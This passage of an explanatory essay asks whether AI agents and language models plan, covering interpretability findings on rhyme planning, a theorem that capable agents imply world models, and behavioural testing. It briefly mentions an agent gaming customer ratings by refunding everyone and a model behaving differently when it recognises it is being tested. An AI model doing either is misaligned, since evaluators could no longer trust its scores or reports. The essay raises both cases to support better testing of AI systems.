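Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends in that word. After a first line that ended in "grab it", activity associated with "rabbit" appeared before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted activity for "green", the model wrote a line that ended in "green".

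As in Sokoban, the researchers found a forecast, changed it and saw the later behaviour change. But the plan covered only one line of verse, and the model may not have compared several possible lines. They also traced the model's workings using a simplified substitute for the network, and found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other results point to less planning. In 2024 Wilson Wu and two colleagues tested whether language models compute things in advance for later words, even when this makes them worse at predicting the next word. They found little sign of this in small models, where the activity that helped with later words mostly helped with the next word too. Larger models did more of it. In 2023 Momennejad and colleagues described networks of connected rooms to language models and asked for routes. The models sometimes invented connections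 or gave routes that looped. Language models have improved greatly since then, so these failures are weak evidence about current ones.

Current models can also write out a plan before they act. These plans are useful evidence, but a plausible plan may not have determined what the model did. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, cite work showing that models' explanations may not reflect how they reached their answers.

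### When success implies a model

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their proof includes a method for recovering the model from the agent's choices.

Suppose an action has a 70 per cent chance of opening a door, but the experimenter does not know this. The agent will try the action ten times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens more than *k* times or that it opens at most *k* times. If *k* is 6, the first goal has a 65 per cent chance of success, so a capable agent picks it. If *k* is 7, the chance falls to 38 per cent, so the agent picks the second. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the experimenter can infer that the probability is about 0.7, and longer sequences of attempts allow a more precise estimate.

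The agent need not be perfect. If it always picks a goal with at least half the best available chance of success, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which puts the probability between about 0.6 and 0.8. The theorem gives no such guarantee for an agent that is good only at goals it can reach in one step, because it may never need to know the later effects of its actions.

The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, that the rules never change, and that every state can eventually be reached from every other. Sokoban violates the last assumption, because a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out. A language model browsing the web violates the first, because it sees only part of its environment.

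The theorem also requires competence at every goal up to a certain length, which no experimenter can check. An environment with 1,000 states and ten actions has about 10 million transition probabilities. Finding the switching point for each probability among 100 attempts takes about seven questions, or 70 million in total. An agent that passes a thousand tests could have learned responses that work for those tests and few others, like the taxi network, which did well until it was forced to take detours.

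The theorem implies that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. Even complete success would not show that the agent plans, because a table listing the best action for every goal and situation would contain the same information, and looking up an entry involves no prediction or comparison of outcomes.

### Behavioural tests or internal analysis

Cherep and colleagues argue that researchers should test AI agents as scientists test animals and people, by observing them, changing their surroundings and inferring their strategies. They point out that agents with the same score may behave very differently. For example, two customer-service agents could earn equally good ratings, one by asking questions and solving the problem, the other by refunding everyone immediately. An experimenter could vary the difficulty of the complaints and count each agent's exchanges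 with the customer. The number should rise with difficulty for the first agent but not the second.

They define such a test more formally. If two agents can have the same score but differ in some property, such as their strategy, the score does not identify that property. A behavioural test must give different results whenever the property differs. The definition also allows different results when the property is the same, so different results alone do not prove that two agents use different strategies.

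The more sophisticated system can also do worse on this test. Cherep and colleagues describe simulated walking robots for which a simple oscillator that ignores its sensors was competitive with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers did much worse and the oscillator kept working. In another study, researchers altered shopping websites as language-model agents browsed them, and found the agents far more sensitive than people to prices, ratings and nudges.

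The properties in their definition belong to the agent's policy, and a planner and a rule can have the same policy. Experimenters don't need to distinguish the two in situations they can test, but they can't test every situation. Looking inside the agent to find its mechanism may help them predict what it will do in the rest. Internal analysis may also help when a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently.

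Cherep and colleagues accept that internal analysis can support strong claims about what causes a system's behaviour, but say the findings are hard to turn into descriptions that hold across different environments. For example, the Sokoban pattern meaning "push this box left" does not help find a plan in a language model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue from neuroscience that activity alone is often not enough to explain what a system computes. A probe's failure to find a plan is also weak evidence that there is none, because the network may store the plan in a form the probe cannot detect.

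The two approaches depend on each other in practice. To tell whether changing the plan had worked, Bush and colleagues needed puzzles in which two plans would lead to visibly different moves. The taxi experiment, by contrast, shows that the network trained on shortest routes could not recover from detours, but not whether it lacked a usable map or had one that it did not use. To find out, an experimenter could train probes to read the network's current junction from its activity and check whether they still give the right junction after a forced turn. If they do, the experimenter could alter that activity to represent a different junction and see whether the next turns suit the new location.
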